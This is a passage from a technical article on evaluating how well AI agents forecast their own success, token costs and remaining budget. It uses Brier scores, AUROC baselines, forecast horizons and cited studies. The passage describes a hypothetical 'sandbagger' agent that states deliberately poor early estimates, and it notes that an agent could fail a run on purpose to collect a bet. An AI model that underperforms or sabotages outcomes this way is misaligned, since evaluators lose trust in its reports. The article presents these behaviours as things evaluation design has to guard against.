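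Comparing the estimate with a baseline deals with the first complaint. At step 1, the baseline uses only information anyone could have at that point, such as the average success rate. If the task is hard to predict, the baseline also scores badly, and the agent only needs to do better than it.

Evaluators can credit learning by scoring the whole sequence of estimates with weights fixed before the run. In the earlier example, the forecaster, sandbagger and tracker each give estimates over ten steps, with the result visible from step 8. A fourth agent, the *learner*, assigns 0.5 to every task at step 1. From step 2 it assigns 0.9 to half the tasks and 0.1 to the rest, and it is calibrated on both groups. Its Brier score is then 0.09, a gain of 0.16 over the baseline at each step, compared with the forecaster's gain of 0.09.

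| Agent | First estimate only | Equal weights | Half the weight on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 0.09 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| Learner | 0 | 0.096 | 0.053 |
| Sandbagger | −0.09 | 0.045 | −0.015 |
| Tracker | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the first estimate has a weight of ½ and each of the other nine steps has a weight of 1/18. The learner's score is then 6 × 0.16/18 = 0.053. The forecaster and the learner tie when the first estimate has about a third of the total weight.

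No choice of weights is correct for every purpose. A user deciding which tasks to hand to an agent needs good first estimates, while a user watching a run in progress can wait for the learner's estimates to improve. As long as the weights are fixed in advance, the sandbagger's bad first estimate lowers its score, whereas it would raise the score if evaluators rewarded improvement.

### How forecasting tournaments handle time

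Human forecasting sites have tried several ways of weighting estimates over time, and each encourages different behaviour.

Good Judgment Open averages daily scores. It carries each forecast forward until the forecaster changes it, and doesn't score the days before the first one. A person who joins on the last day, when the answer is almost certain, can therefore get an excellent average. To reduce this advantage, the site's leaderboards compare each forecaster's score with the crowd's median score on the same days, then multiply the difference by the share of days on which the person had an active forecast.

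Scores relative to other people can be manipulated. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who opens puppet accounts and uses them to make bad forecasts, so that her own look better. Agents can't improve their scores this way when they are scored against a fixed baseline.

Metaculus also averages over time, but it scores the time before a person's first prediction as zero, the same as a chance prediction. In its example, a person skips the first day of a five-day question and then predicts 40%, 70%, 70% and 80%. The event happens, so the daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, for an average of 27. Forecasters who expect to beat chance therefore have a reason to predict from the first day.

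Averaging scores over time also favors forecasters who check the news often. In an essay on its scoring choices, Metaculus accepts that forecasters with good judgement may score poorly because they lack time to update. It keeps the average because it wants up-to-date forecasts for its readers. Evaluators can avoid the problem by asking every agent for an estimate at the same steps. Otherwise, an agent that answers 50 times may beat one that answers five times simply because its estimates are more recent.

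A spot score counts only the forecast standing at one fixed moment, so forecasters don't need to keep updating. Metaculus has considered setting that moment at 10% of the way through a question's lifetime. This would test early judgement, but people would have an incentive to wait until just before the deadline and no incentive to update afterwards. When testing an AI agent, an evaluator can set the moment before any feedback exists, so the agent gains no advantage by waiting.

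The fourth approach, a hidden period, was a response to copying. Metaculus (2022) calculated that a simple program copying the crowd's median forecast would have won one of its tournaments, with about 15% of the prize money, while contributing nothing. Metaculus now hides the median at the start of many questions and can base part or all of a forecaster's participation credit on that period. In a worked example with a $1,000 prize pool, the copying program won $68 when participation counted throughout and nothing when only the hidden period counted.

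A smarter program could forecast 50% while the median is hidden and start copying it later. The tracker does the same with test results instead of the crowd's forecast. Metaculus estimated from two past tournaments that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question's duration would have put such a program in the bottom half of the rankings. Giving extra weight to an agent's estimates before it receives feedback penalizes tracking in the same way.

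### Eliciting what a forecaster expects to learn

The learner and the tracker both estimate 0.5 at step 1, so no score for that estimate alone can distinguish them. The difference still matters to a user, because the learner is worth checking again at step 2, while the tracker will provide no new information until the result is visible.

*Dynamic Belief Elicitation*, a 2018 working paper by Chambers and Lambert that *Econometrica* published in 2021, shows how payments can reveal this difference. Under its scheme, a forecaster maximizes its expected payment only by honestly reporting its first belief, the information it expects to receive and, later, what it learned.

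The idea is easiest to see as a choice between two offers. At step 1, each agent can take one of these:

- $6, whatever happens.
- The right to choose at step 2 between a bet that pays $10 if the run succeeds and a bet that pays $10 if it fails.

The tracker knows it will still be at 0.5 at step 2, when either bet would be worth 0.5 × $10 = $5, so it takes the $6. The learner expects to be at 0.9 or 0.1 by then and will bet on the likelier result, which is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9, so it turns down the $6 and waits to bet. Their choices show what each agent expects to learn, even though both gave the same first estimate.

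A single choice reveals only a little, so Chambers and Lambert combine many. The forecaster reports a full distribution, F, over the probabilities it might hold later. The learner's would be a half chance of 0.9 and a half chance of 0.1. The evaluator then draws two amounts, a and b, at random between $0 and $1. The forecaster will either receive a immediately or continue to a second stage, where it can have b for certain or a bet that pays $1 if the run succeeds. If P is its probability at that stage, continuing is worth

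φ(b) = E[max(b, P)]

where the average is over the reported F. The evaluator pays a if it is at least φ(b), and otherwise continues.

With b = 0.5, the learner's honest report gives φ = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. If a = 0.60, the evaluator continues and the learner expects 70 cents. If the learner had claimed it would learn nothing, φ would have been 0.50 and it would have received only 60 cents. Exaggerating can also lose money. If the learner had claimed it would know the result for certain, φ would have been 0.75. With a = 0.72, the evaluator would then continue and the learner would expect 70 cents instead of 72.

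Averaged over all draws, a false report that changes φ(b) to φ̃(b) costs the forecaster

½ ∫ (φ̃(b) − φ(b))² db

with b running from 0 to 1. This is a squared error, much like the Brier score. It is zero only for an honest report, but it can be small. A learner that claimed it would learn nothing would lose about half a cent on average, when the largest possible payment is $1. Evaluators who want a stronger incentive have to raise the stakes.

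The evaluator doesn't need to ask for the first estimate separately, because it is the average of F. For the learner, this is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. To find out the later belief, the evaluator asks for the probability at step 2 and uses the answer to choose, on the forecaster's behalf, between b and the bet. The forecaster must not see a or b before it answers. A learner that believes 0.9 but says 0.6 would be worse off whenever b fell between those values, because it would receive b instead of a bet worth 90 cents.

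It might seem simpler to score the later estimate against the outcome and the first forecast against the later estimate. This gives the forecaster a reason to make its own prediction come true. Suppose it predicted that it would reach 0.9 but now believes 0.7. If it states q, its expected penalty, leaving out a constant, is

(q − 0.7)² + (q − 0.9)²

which is lowest at q = 0.8. Chambers and Lambert show that this problem is general. The payment for the later report has to depend on the earlier one, as it does in their scheme.

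The method also extends to forecasters that don't know when information will arrive, which then report a distribution over dates too. An agent could use this to state when it expects to find out whether its fix works. Grading doesn't require paying anyone, so evaluators can replace the random draws with their average and get a fixed scoring formula.

The method relies on strong assumptions. The forecaster must revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule and try to maximise its expected payment, and the evaluator must eventually see the outcome. In the basic version, the forecaster must also be indifferent to risk. The models in Barkan and colleagues' job experiment were all risk-averse, so they might take a fixed payment even when a bet was worth more on average. Chambers and Lambert solve this by replacing a payment of, say, 70 cents with a 70% chance of $1.

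Whether a language model responds to such payments at all is an empirical question. The job experiment is somewhat encouraging, since the models' decisions largely fitted the probabilities they stated. But honest reports can still be inaccurate, because an overconfident agent would truthfully report an overconfident distribution.

An agent still working on the task can also affect the outcome it is betting on. The simple menu above pays $10 for a failed run, which the agent could collect by failing on purpose. The version with random amounts never pays for failure, but an agent that has already received a fixed payment gains nothing more by succeeding. Using a separate forecaster that can't affect the run avoids both problems, and Kaddour and colleagues did this for their estimates.

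## Separating foresight from easy tasks and elapsed time

An agent that gives a good first estimate may simply have recognised an easy task. Its later estimates can look good for an even duller reason: long runs usually fail, so an agent that grows less confident with every step will be right more often than not. Hathidara names three reasons why Hathidara's agents might give higher estimates on successful runs than on failed ones:

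- The task is easy.
- The run is near its end.
- This attempt is going well.

Only the last is foresight about the attempt. Users deciding whether to stop a run need that foresight, because they have already chosen the task and can see how much time has passed.

### Skill on two islands

Weather forecasters encountered the easy-task problem decades ago. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) describes a hypothetical planet with two small islands where nobody can predict the weather. The best anyone can do is state each island's long-run weather frequencies.

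Suppose the temperature rises above zero on 80% of days on one island and 20% on another. A forecaster who states 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second every day gets a Brier score of 0.16, the same as the forecaster in the earlier 100-task example. Forecasting the overall average scores 0.25, so the skill score is 0.36. Yet these forecasts never change, and they don't help any islander decide whether to take a coat tomorrow. In Hamill and Juras' simulations, the apparent skill grew as the difference between the two climates increased, and so did a score based on AUROC. They prefer to analyse each island separately, which gives each forecast a skill of zero because it is the same as its island's average.

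Tasks differ in how attempts usually turn out, so an agent can score well on its estimates across a benchmark by knowing the typical outcome for each task, even if it can't predict how its current attempt will go.

### Four comparisons on a toy example

Hathidara calculates AUROC in four ways, which differ in which successes and failures they pair. Every step has the same success or failure label as its run, so a failed run with four steps contributes four estimates to the failure group.

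Suppose an agent makes two attempts at task A and two at task B:

| Attempt | Outcome | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Success | 0.9 | 0.8 | – | – |
| A2 | Success | 0.9 | 0.8 | – | – |
| B1 | Success | 0.6 | 0.5 | – | – |
| B2 | Failure | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

This agent can identify A as easier, but it can't distinguish B1 from B2. It lowers its estimate by 0.1 at every step, whatever happens.

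The **pooled** comparison pairs each of the six estimates from successful runs with each of the four from the failed run, giving 24 pairs. The four estimates on task A are higher in all 16 of their pairs. B1's 0.6 is higher in three pairs and tied in one, and its 0.5 is higher in two, tied in one and lower in one. Ties count half, so the AUROC is (16 + 3.5 + 2.5)/24 = 0.92.

The between-task AUROC uses each task's average estimate, 0.85 for A and 0.48 for B, in place of the individual estimates. Task A's estimate is still the higher one in its 16 pairs, and the eight pairs inside task B become ties, which count as half each. The AUROC is (16 + 4)/24 = 0.83.

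The within-task comparison pairs only attempts at the same task, then averages over the tasks that have both a success and a failure. Task A drops out because it has no failures. In task B, the successful attempt scores 6 out of a possible 8, for an AUROC of 0.75. The whole advantage comes from B2's two extra steps, though it may look like the agent can predict which attempt will work.

When the comparison is limited to the same task and the same step, B1 and B2 tie at steps 1 and 2, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

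If the agent had some foresight and stated 0.7 and 0.6 during B1, the same-step AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 1, while the pooled AUROC would rise only from 0.92 to 0.98.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that explains why the pooled figure moves so little. If λ is the share of pairs that come from the same task, then

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC on same-task pairs) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC on pairs from different tasks)

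In the original example, λ = 8/24, so the pooled AUROC is ⅓ × 0.75 + ⅔ × 1 = 0.92. Real benchmarks have many more tasks, so λ is far smaller. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* reports a λ of 0.07% for a set of 500 coding tasks with ten attempts each. If an agent there improved from guessing to perfect on same-task pairs alone, its pooled AUROC would rise by about 0.0003.

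When each task has only one attempt, λ is zero and the pooled figure can't show where the agent's success comes from. Kaddour and colleagues evaluated one run per task for each model, so their AUROCs don't show whether a reviewer recognised a bad patch or just a hard task.

### A rule that only counts steps

Hathidara's step-counting baseline replaces the agent's estimate at step t with −t to show how much elapsed time can explain. In the toy example, this baseline gets a pooled AUROC of 0.75.

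The rule works because failed attempts last longer. On ALFWorld, where a run could take up to 30 steps, the untrained agent succeeded in 20% of its runs, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful runs. With all steps pooled, the rule had an AUROC of 0.817, against 0.740 for the agent's own estimates. Over the first three steps, the rule's AUROC fell to 0.499. At the first step it is always 0.5, because every run has the same step number, so an agent that scores above 0.5 there must be using something other than elapsed time.

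Evaluators can also reintroduce elapsed time by accident if they request estimates at a fixed fraction of each run. A quarter of the way through is step 5 of a 20-step run but step 20 of an 80-step run, so the step number reveals how long the run will last. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* measured this leak with Automata, a predictor that reads the agent's actions. Automata had an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark but only 0.57 at a fixed step where it had seen a similar number of actions. Kaddour and colleagues and Li and colleagues both placed their mid-run checkpoints by fraction. The leak probably made those mid-run estimates look better than they were, though they still ranked runs poorly.

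### What training changed

Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on recordings of its own untrained play. The training rewarded the model for stating a confidence close to the eventual outcome. Pooled AUROC rose in all three environments:

| Environment | Untrained | Trained | Position and output length alone | Trained, with position and length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
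| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output beat the trained agent on ALFWorld and TextWorld. The trained agent did better on WebShop, though that result is based on only about 20 successes.

The last column uses the part of the agent's confidence that position and length don't explain. These figures were close to 0.5 before training, so training did improve them. But Hathidara had only one recording of each game, so the improvement could still have come from learning to spot easy games.

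To separate tasks from attempts, Hathidara trained the agent again on live ALFWorld games, with six attempts at each training task, and tested it on 128 new tasks. Four versions of the training rewarded accurate confidence in slightly different ways, while a control rewarded the agent only for giving a readable number.

| AUROC on ALFWorld | Untrained | Control | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
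| Pooled, first step | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642–0.700 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within a task, first step | 0.529 | 0.507 | 0.450–0.602 |
| Within a task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Within a task at the same step, all steps | 0.633 | 0.646 | 0.607–0.685 |

The clear gain at the first step comes from ranking tasks by difficulty. All attempts at a task open with the same scene, and the agent stated its confidence before it saw the result of its first action, so it could have been judging either the task or its own opening move. Within a task, its first estimates were no better than guessing at which attempts would succeed, which rules out the opening move as an important source of the gain.

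Hathidara attributes this to the training groups. When all six attempts at a task ended the same way, training pushed the agent's confidence on that task towards the shared outcome, starting from the first step. The untrained agent could already rank tasks after some feedback, and training taught it to do so sooner.

None of the four versions met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance for within-task AUROC over the first three steps. The untrained agent's same-step figure of 0.633 suggests a modest ability to tell attempts apart, which training didn't detectably change. But this may not be foresight, because attempts at the same step of the same task can already have different visible results. By step 10, the agent may have found the object it needs in one attempt and still be opening empty drawers in another.

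The results on TextWorld were more hopeful. On the tasks where Hathidara could compare the trained and untrained agents, training raised within-task AUROC by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three, but the gain vanished over the full run. The starting point was also low. Over the first three steps, the agent's within-task AUROC was 0.476 before training and 0.506 after, compared with 0.517 for the control. The training may mostly have removed a misleading signal, and Hathidara doesn't credit the gain to the confidence reward.

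These within-task results rest on so few tasks that a real improvement in foresight could easily have gone unnoticed. Of the 128 ALFWorld test tasks, only 15 to 20 had both a success and a failure for any one version of the agent, and each comparison with the untrained agent used between 7 and 13. A larger model with 14 billion parameters had six or seven such tasks. On live WebShop, the agent succeeded in about 1% of its runs, which left two or three such tasks.

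Larger datasets give similar results, though. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* includes 67,074 coding runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger model, with 1,741 tasks on which some runs succeeded and others failed. Predictors that read the first two to twenty turns of a run had within-task AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.50, about chance level. In another dataset, covering 17 models, failures were easiest to predict for weak models, with an AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. These predictors were separate from the agents, which could in principle have had information that the predictors lacked.

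Bulut looked for such hidden knowledge in a model's internal state as it began to solve maths problems. After four tokens, a simple classifier applied to that state had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but its within-problem AUROC was 0.496 on 22 problems with 256 attempts each. A follow-up search found a weak signal about individual attempts from around the 32nd token (AUROC 0.556), but most of it came from three problems on which failures were rare.

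### Baselines to run

No single baseline covers all these explanations, so evaluators should compare an agent's estimates with several.

| Baseline | What it predicts | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | The same probability for every run | The agent can tell some runs from others, for whatever reason |
| Task success rate | The share of other attempts at this task that succeeded | The agent knows more than how hard the task is |
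| Position | The success rate of past runs that had lasted this long | The agent is using more than elapsed time |
| Last visible result | The success rate of past runs after the same result at the same step | The agent is updating, not just tracking |
| Linear extrapolation | Future spending at the average rate so far | The agent anticipates changes in cost |
| Outside model | Its own estimate from the same transcript | The agent knows something the transcript doesn't reveal |

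**Average success rate.** Hathidara's training cut the Brier score over all ALFWorld steps from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. An agent that always stated 5.7%, the share of steps from successful runs, would score 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054, so most of the improvement came from learning that success was rare.

**Task success rate.** Evaluators must leave the current run out of this rate, or its outcome will help to predict itself. But leaving it out makes the baseline rank every failure above every success at the same task. If six of ten attempts succeed, for example, a successful attempt has five successes among the other nine, while a failed one has six. For within-task comparisons, evaluators should instead give all attempts at a task the same score, which yields 0.5.

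A run's own record can add very little to this baseline. In the 17-model dataset, the results of other attempts by the same model predicted outcomes with a pooled AUROC of 0.894. Adding features of the complete current run raised the AUROC to 0.923 but left the Brier score at 0.103.

Even when a task has no earlier attempts, its description is informative. Bulut built a baseline from the model's identity and each maths problem's topic, difficulty label and surface features such as length, which had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measurements of the model's internal activity over its first 512 tokens gave 0.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

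Agents don't always match the simple baseline set by the last visible result. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) compared agents' verdicts on their own work with those of a judge model reading the transcript. When the measure of success was hidden, the judge's rate of wrongly finding progress was 0.44 and the agents' was 0.56. When success was visible in the transcript, the judge's rate fell to zero, but the agents' fell only to 0.50. It helps to ask about progress and the final outcome separately, as *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) does, because an agent that misreads its current state is unlikely to forecast well from it.

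**Linear extrapolation.** For costs, the natural rule is to assume that spending continues at its average rate. If an agent has spent C after k of T steps, the rule predicts a remaining cost of

(C / k) × T − C

If the remaining steps use tokens at the same average rate, an agent that has used 90,000 tokens in the first 3 of 12 steps will need (90,000 / 3) × 12 − 90,000 = 270,000 more. To estimate more accurately than this rule, the agent needs information about the remaining work, such as that the steps using the most tokens are already done.

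Lin and colleagues used this rule in their simulated warehouse, where agents beat it for some kinds of cost but not consistently for others. Every warehouse run lasts 12 turns, so T is known from the start. Most agent tasks have no fixed length, and an evaluator who sets T to the actual number of steps gives the baseline information that wasn't available during the run. Using the typical length of past runs is fairer.

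**Outside model.** This is the only baseline in the list that tests self-knowledge, and research on it so far mostly covers single questions rather than long tasks. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at judging whether either model had answered exam questions correctly. A stronger outside model can therefore predict a model's results better than the model itself because of its general ability, so evaluators should have each model predict both its own results and the other's. When the two models saw only the questions, they were about equally good at predicting either model's results.

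*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why outsiders do so well. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. On questions where the models' results differed, a model's internal state predicted its own results better than another model's internal state did, though only for factual questions. A model may have some private information about what it can recall, but no similar advantage in judging its own reasoning.

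Other tests have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict their own and each other's behaviour, and found no advantage for self-prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped to predict their behaviour more than explanations from other models that had given the same answers. Some of that advantage may come from access to private reasoning, so evaluators of agents should also give the outside model the agent's reasoning if they can get it. Otherwise the agent may predict its own behaviour better only because it has more information.

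An agent that merely equals the outside model can still give useful estimates. But its user could get the same information without asking it.

### Knowing which tasks one will fail

An agent's knowledge of which tasks it will fail is real and can be valuable, even if an evaluation of updating discounts it. Hathidara's untrained agent succeeded on 20% of its ALFWorld runs overall. It succeeded 36% of the time on the half of the tasks where its early confidence was highest, and 56% of the time on the top quarter.

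Knowing about the tasks can be more useful than knowing about individual attempts. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* replayed recorded coding runs under fixed token budgets. With 2 million tokens, a policy that favoured tasks with a high expected success rate per token solved an average of 162 out of 500 tasks, compared with 53 for taking the tasks in turn. On another model's runs, stopping unpromising attempts after five turns did no better than taking the tasks in turn. Simulated monitors began to help only when their within-task AUROC reached 0.84 to 0.93, while real monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55 at that stage. However, the replay supplied each task's average token use in advance, which a user with new tasks wouldn't have.

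But the policy that solved 162 tasks started from a different model's success rates on the same tasks and didn't rely on the agent's estimates. Those rates had a correlation of 0.86 with the agent's own success rates. Much of what an agent knows about its likely failures is therefore knowledge of which tasks are hard for models in general. An agent shows self-knowledge only if its estimates beat a baseline built from other models' results, for example by predicting that it will fail a task that similar models usually solve.

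Evaluators can fairly answer the objection by grading the two abilities separately. To grade how well an agent chooses tasks, they can compare its first estimates across tasks with a difficulty baseline. To grade how well it decides whether to stop a run, they can compare attempts at the same task and step, using the last visible result as the baseline. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) proposes going further and judging predictors by the decisions they improve, at equal budgets and with false alarms and monitoring costs included. Under such a test, an agent that knows only which tasks are beyond it could do well at choosing tasks but would gain nothing from interrupting its own runs.

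## How far ahead an estimate carries information

An agent's estimates can beat every baseline and still come too late to be useful. If they beat the baselines only one step before the result appears, a user who stops the run because of them saves one step. The *forecast horizon* is the longest time before the reveal point at which an agent's estimates still beat the baseline. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, publishes an unrelated measure called the "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks an agent can complete.

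### Horizons in weather and economics

Weather forecasters compare their predictions with *climatology*, the range of weather recorded at the same place and time of year. In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) define the horizon as the lead time at which a forecast stops being more skilful than climatology. They studied 107 forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, each reaching 32 days ahead and combining 51 simulations into a probability distribution. For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns, the horizon outside the tropics was 22 days in the northern hemisphere and 19 in the southern.

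Buizza and Leutbecher used retrospective forecasts for the previous 20 years to remove known biases before measuring skill. They counted a forecast as skilful only if its advantage was significant at the 99% level, and they allowed for the correlation between forecasts issued a few days apart. Where forecasts were still skilful on the last day the data could test, they reported the horizon as greater than that day.

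Economists have a similar measure. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, test whether a forecast's average squared error is smaller than the variance of the outcome, which is the error from always predicting the long-run average. They start one period ahead and move further out until the test no longer finds an advantage. The horizon is the last distance at which it did. Professional forecasters publish quarterly forecasts up to six quarters ahead, but their GDP growth forecasts were informative for only two quarters on average across the countries studied.

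For a forecaster that uses its information rationally,

Expected squared error = variance of the outcomes − variance of the forecasts

The forecaster in the earlier three-agent example gives 0.8 on half its tasks and 0.2 on the rest, so its forecasts have a variance of 0.09 and its Brier score is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. A rational forecaster that has no useful information gives the average every time. Varying the estimates for no good reason leads to a worse score than this baseline.

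Breitung and Knüppel also offer a test that checks only whether forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated. This test was more reliable in simulations with small samples. An agent with inflated estimates can pass it and fail the test based on squared error. Its estimates then contain information that a user could recover by rescaling them.

The horizon also depends on what is being forecast. Breitung and Knüppel cite an earlier finding that forecasts of quarter-on-quarter GDP growth are barely informative beyond one quarter, whereas forecasts of year-on-year growth are informative for about four. A year-on-year figure for the next quarter includes growth from three quarters that have already happened. Similarly, an agent's total token use includes tokens it has already used, which makes the total easier to forecast than the remainder. Evaluators should therefore measure the horizon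 using forecasts of the remaining tokens.

### Measuring an agent's horizon

For agents, the procedure counts backwards from the reveal point.

1. In each run, mark the reveal point. If the agent never sees a result, use the end of the run.
2. Number the earlier steps by their distance from that point.
3. At each distance, compute the skill score over all runs that have an estimate there. The baseline may use only what was visible at that step.
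4. Put a confidence interval around each skill score by resampling whole tasks, keeping all the runs of a task together.
5. Start next to the reveal point and move back until the interval includes zero. The last distance with clearly positive skill is the horizon.

Resampling whole tasks matters because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 162 judgements about 47 failed runs, with up to three runs from the same task. For one proportion, a standard interval that treated the judgements as independent ran from 75% to 87%. Resampling whole tasks widened the interval to 70% to 92%.

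Working outwards from the reveal point reduces the risk of reporting a horizon by chance. Suppose an evaluator tests a pure tracker at 20 distances, with a 5% chance of a false positive at each. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears to show skill is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. If the evaluator instead starts at the nearest distance and stops at the first one where the estimates show no skill, the chance of reporting any horizon is 5%.

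Reporting only the horizon assumes that skill only declines with distance, which is true of rational forecasters but not of all agents. Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models they tested ranked tasks most accurately early in the run and less accurately later. Evaluators should therefore publish skill at every distance along with the horizon.

In the earlier example, the result is visible from step 8, so step 1 is seven steps ahead. The table also includes the learner, whose estimate starts at 0.5 and is well informed from step 2.

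| Agent | Skill seven steps ahead | Skill one to six steps ahead | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 0.36 | 0.36 | At least 7 steps |
| Learner | 0 | 0.64 | 6 steps |
| Sandbagger | −0.36 | 0.36 | 6 steps |
| Tracker | 0 | 0 | None |

The forecaster's horizon is "at least" seven steps because the run has no earlier estimates to test. The learner has a shorter horizon than the forecaster but much more skill within it. The horizon alone doesn't distinguish the learner from the sandbagger.

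Counting steps backwards from the reveal point can also make an agent look skilled when it isn't, because the distance to that point is known only afterwards. Suppose every success becomes visible at step 10 and every failure at step 30. Three steps before the reveal point, the successes are at step 7 and the failures at step 27. An agent that lowered its estimate at every step, whatever happened, would rank every success above every failure. The baseline therefore has to include the step number, as the position-only baseline does.

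### Confidence during long research tasks

Li and colleagues measured how informative agents' confidence is at different points in a run. They tested five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on 646 questions from three benchmarks. BrowseComp requires finding obscure facts on the web, the second benchmark is its Chinese counterpart, and the third is the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 searches and page visits per attempt, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each search or page visit.

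The average AUROC of 0.85 reported earlier applied only to the final step. It was at most 0.60 halfway through a run and still below 0.70 at the 90% point. A BrowseComp run lasted about 32 steps on average, so most of the improvement came in roughly the last three. Neither measures based on the model's token probabilities nor classifiers that combined five measures did better at any point before the end. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62.

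With almost 26,000 runs, even an AUROC of 0.60 is well above chance, but it has little practical use. If a user had stopped every run with a confidence below 90% at the halfway point, 64% of the stopped runs would have been failures, compared with 62% if the user had stopped runs at random. At the end of the run, 88% of the runs below the same threshold were failures, and they made up 76% of all failures.

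The confidence values were also far too high. Halfway through, they averaged 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Their Brier score was therefore at least the square of the gap between those averages, (0.7705 − 0.3077)² = 0.214. Always stating the success rate would have scored 0.213 or better, so the raw values had no skill as forecasts of success at the halfway point.

In their main prompt, however, Li and colleagues asked the agents how likely the next action was to find useful information, not how likely the run was to succeed. Even perfectly accurate confidence in single steps doesn't determine a run's chance of success. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a 100-step run that succeeds only 37% of the time even though each step independently succeeds 99% of the time.

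Li and colleagues found the same pattern with two prompts that asked whether continuing on the current path would lead to the right answer, though they tested these on only one model and two benchmarks. These prompts still leave out the chance that the agent will change course. An agent might give its current path a 20% chance of success and the whole task 60%, because it has other ideas to try. Asking directly about the whole run might work better, but Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues both did so on coding tasks and also found that estimates made during the run were weak at ranking successes above failures.

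### Abandoned search directions

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70% and then 65%. Its confidence was 60% when it switched to the Nobel Prize clue and 55% when it combined the clues. The combined search led to Francis L. Bartels, and the agent's confidence rose to 95%. The early estimates were based on searches that the agent soon abandoned, so they had little to do with whether it would find the answer.

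Li and colleagues found switches by searching the transcripts for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They also labelled 200 transcripts by hand. Nearly every switch the search found in these was real, but it missed about a quarter of the real switches. The search found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run.

If switching breaks the link between confidence and outcome, confidence should become more informative after the last switch, and it did. In the five steps before that switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

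Hard questions could produce this pattern by causing both more switching and less informative confidence. Li and colleagues therefore split one model's BrowseComp questions by how many of its eight attempts succeeded:

| Questions | Success rate | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (0–2 successes) | 5% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Medium (3–5) | 50% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
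| Easy (6–8) | 91% | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The improvement appears in all three groups, so difficulty doesn't explain it. But steps after the last switch are closer to the end of the run, where confidence would probably be more informative anyway. A better test would compare estimates made at the same distance from the end, between runs that had recently changed direction and runs that had not.

Coding tasks provide some further support. Li and colleagues expected less switching in coding than in search, because editing a file restricts what the agent can do next, while searching changes nothing. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, runs averaged 2.1 switches, and confidence halfway through a run had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models.

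Switching probably isn't the whole explanation. Agents switched even less often on Humanity's Last Exam, averaging 1.3 times per run, but their early confidence was a weak predictor there too. The comparison is imperfect because Li and colleagues measured early confidence only in runs of at least 11 steps, which may have contained more switches than average. The TerminalBench result may also come partly from agents recognising hard tasks, because the AUROC compares runs of different tasks.

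### Forecasting the remaining budget

In *BAGEN*, Lin and colleagues tested budget forecasts instead of confidence estimates. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed runs in four settings: Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), question answering with a search tool, SWE-bench, and the simulated warehouse. Lin and colleagues then replayed each run to the model that had produced it. After every turn except the last, the model gave a range for the remaining budget or answered "impossible".

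Under the scoring rule described earlier, a range from L to H scores 1 − (H − L)/R if it contains the remaining amount R, with a minimum of 0. Answering "impossible" on a successful run scores 0. Because the width is divided by R, a range of a given width loses fewer points when the true amount is large, and this rewards guessing high. Suppose an agent believes that the remaining amount is equally likely to be anything from 50,000 to 150,000 tokens. Its best answer is about 96,000 to 150,000, even though this range has only a 54% chance of being right. A tendency to guess low is therefore a fault under this formula, while a low hit rate is not necessarily one.

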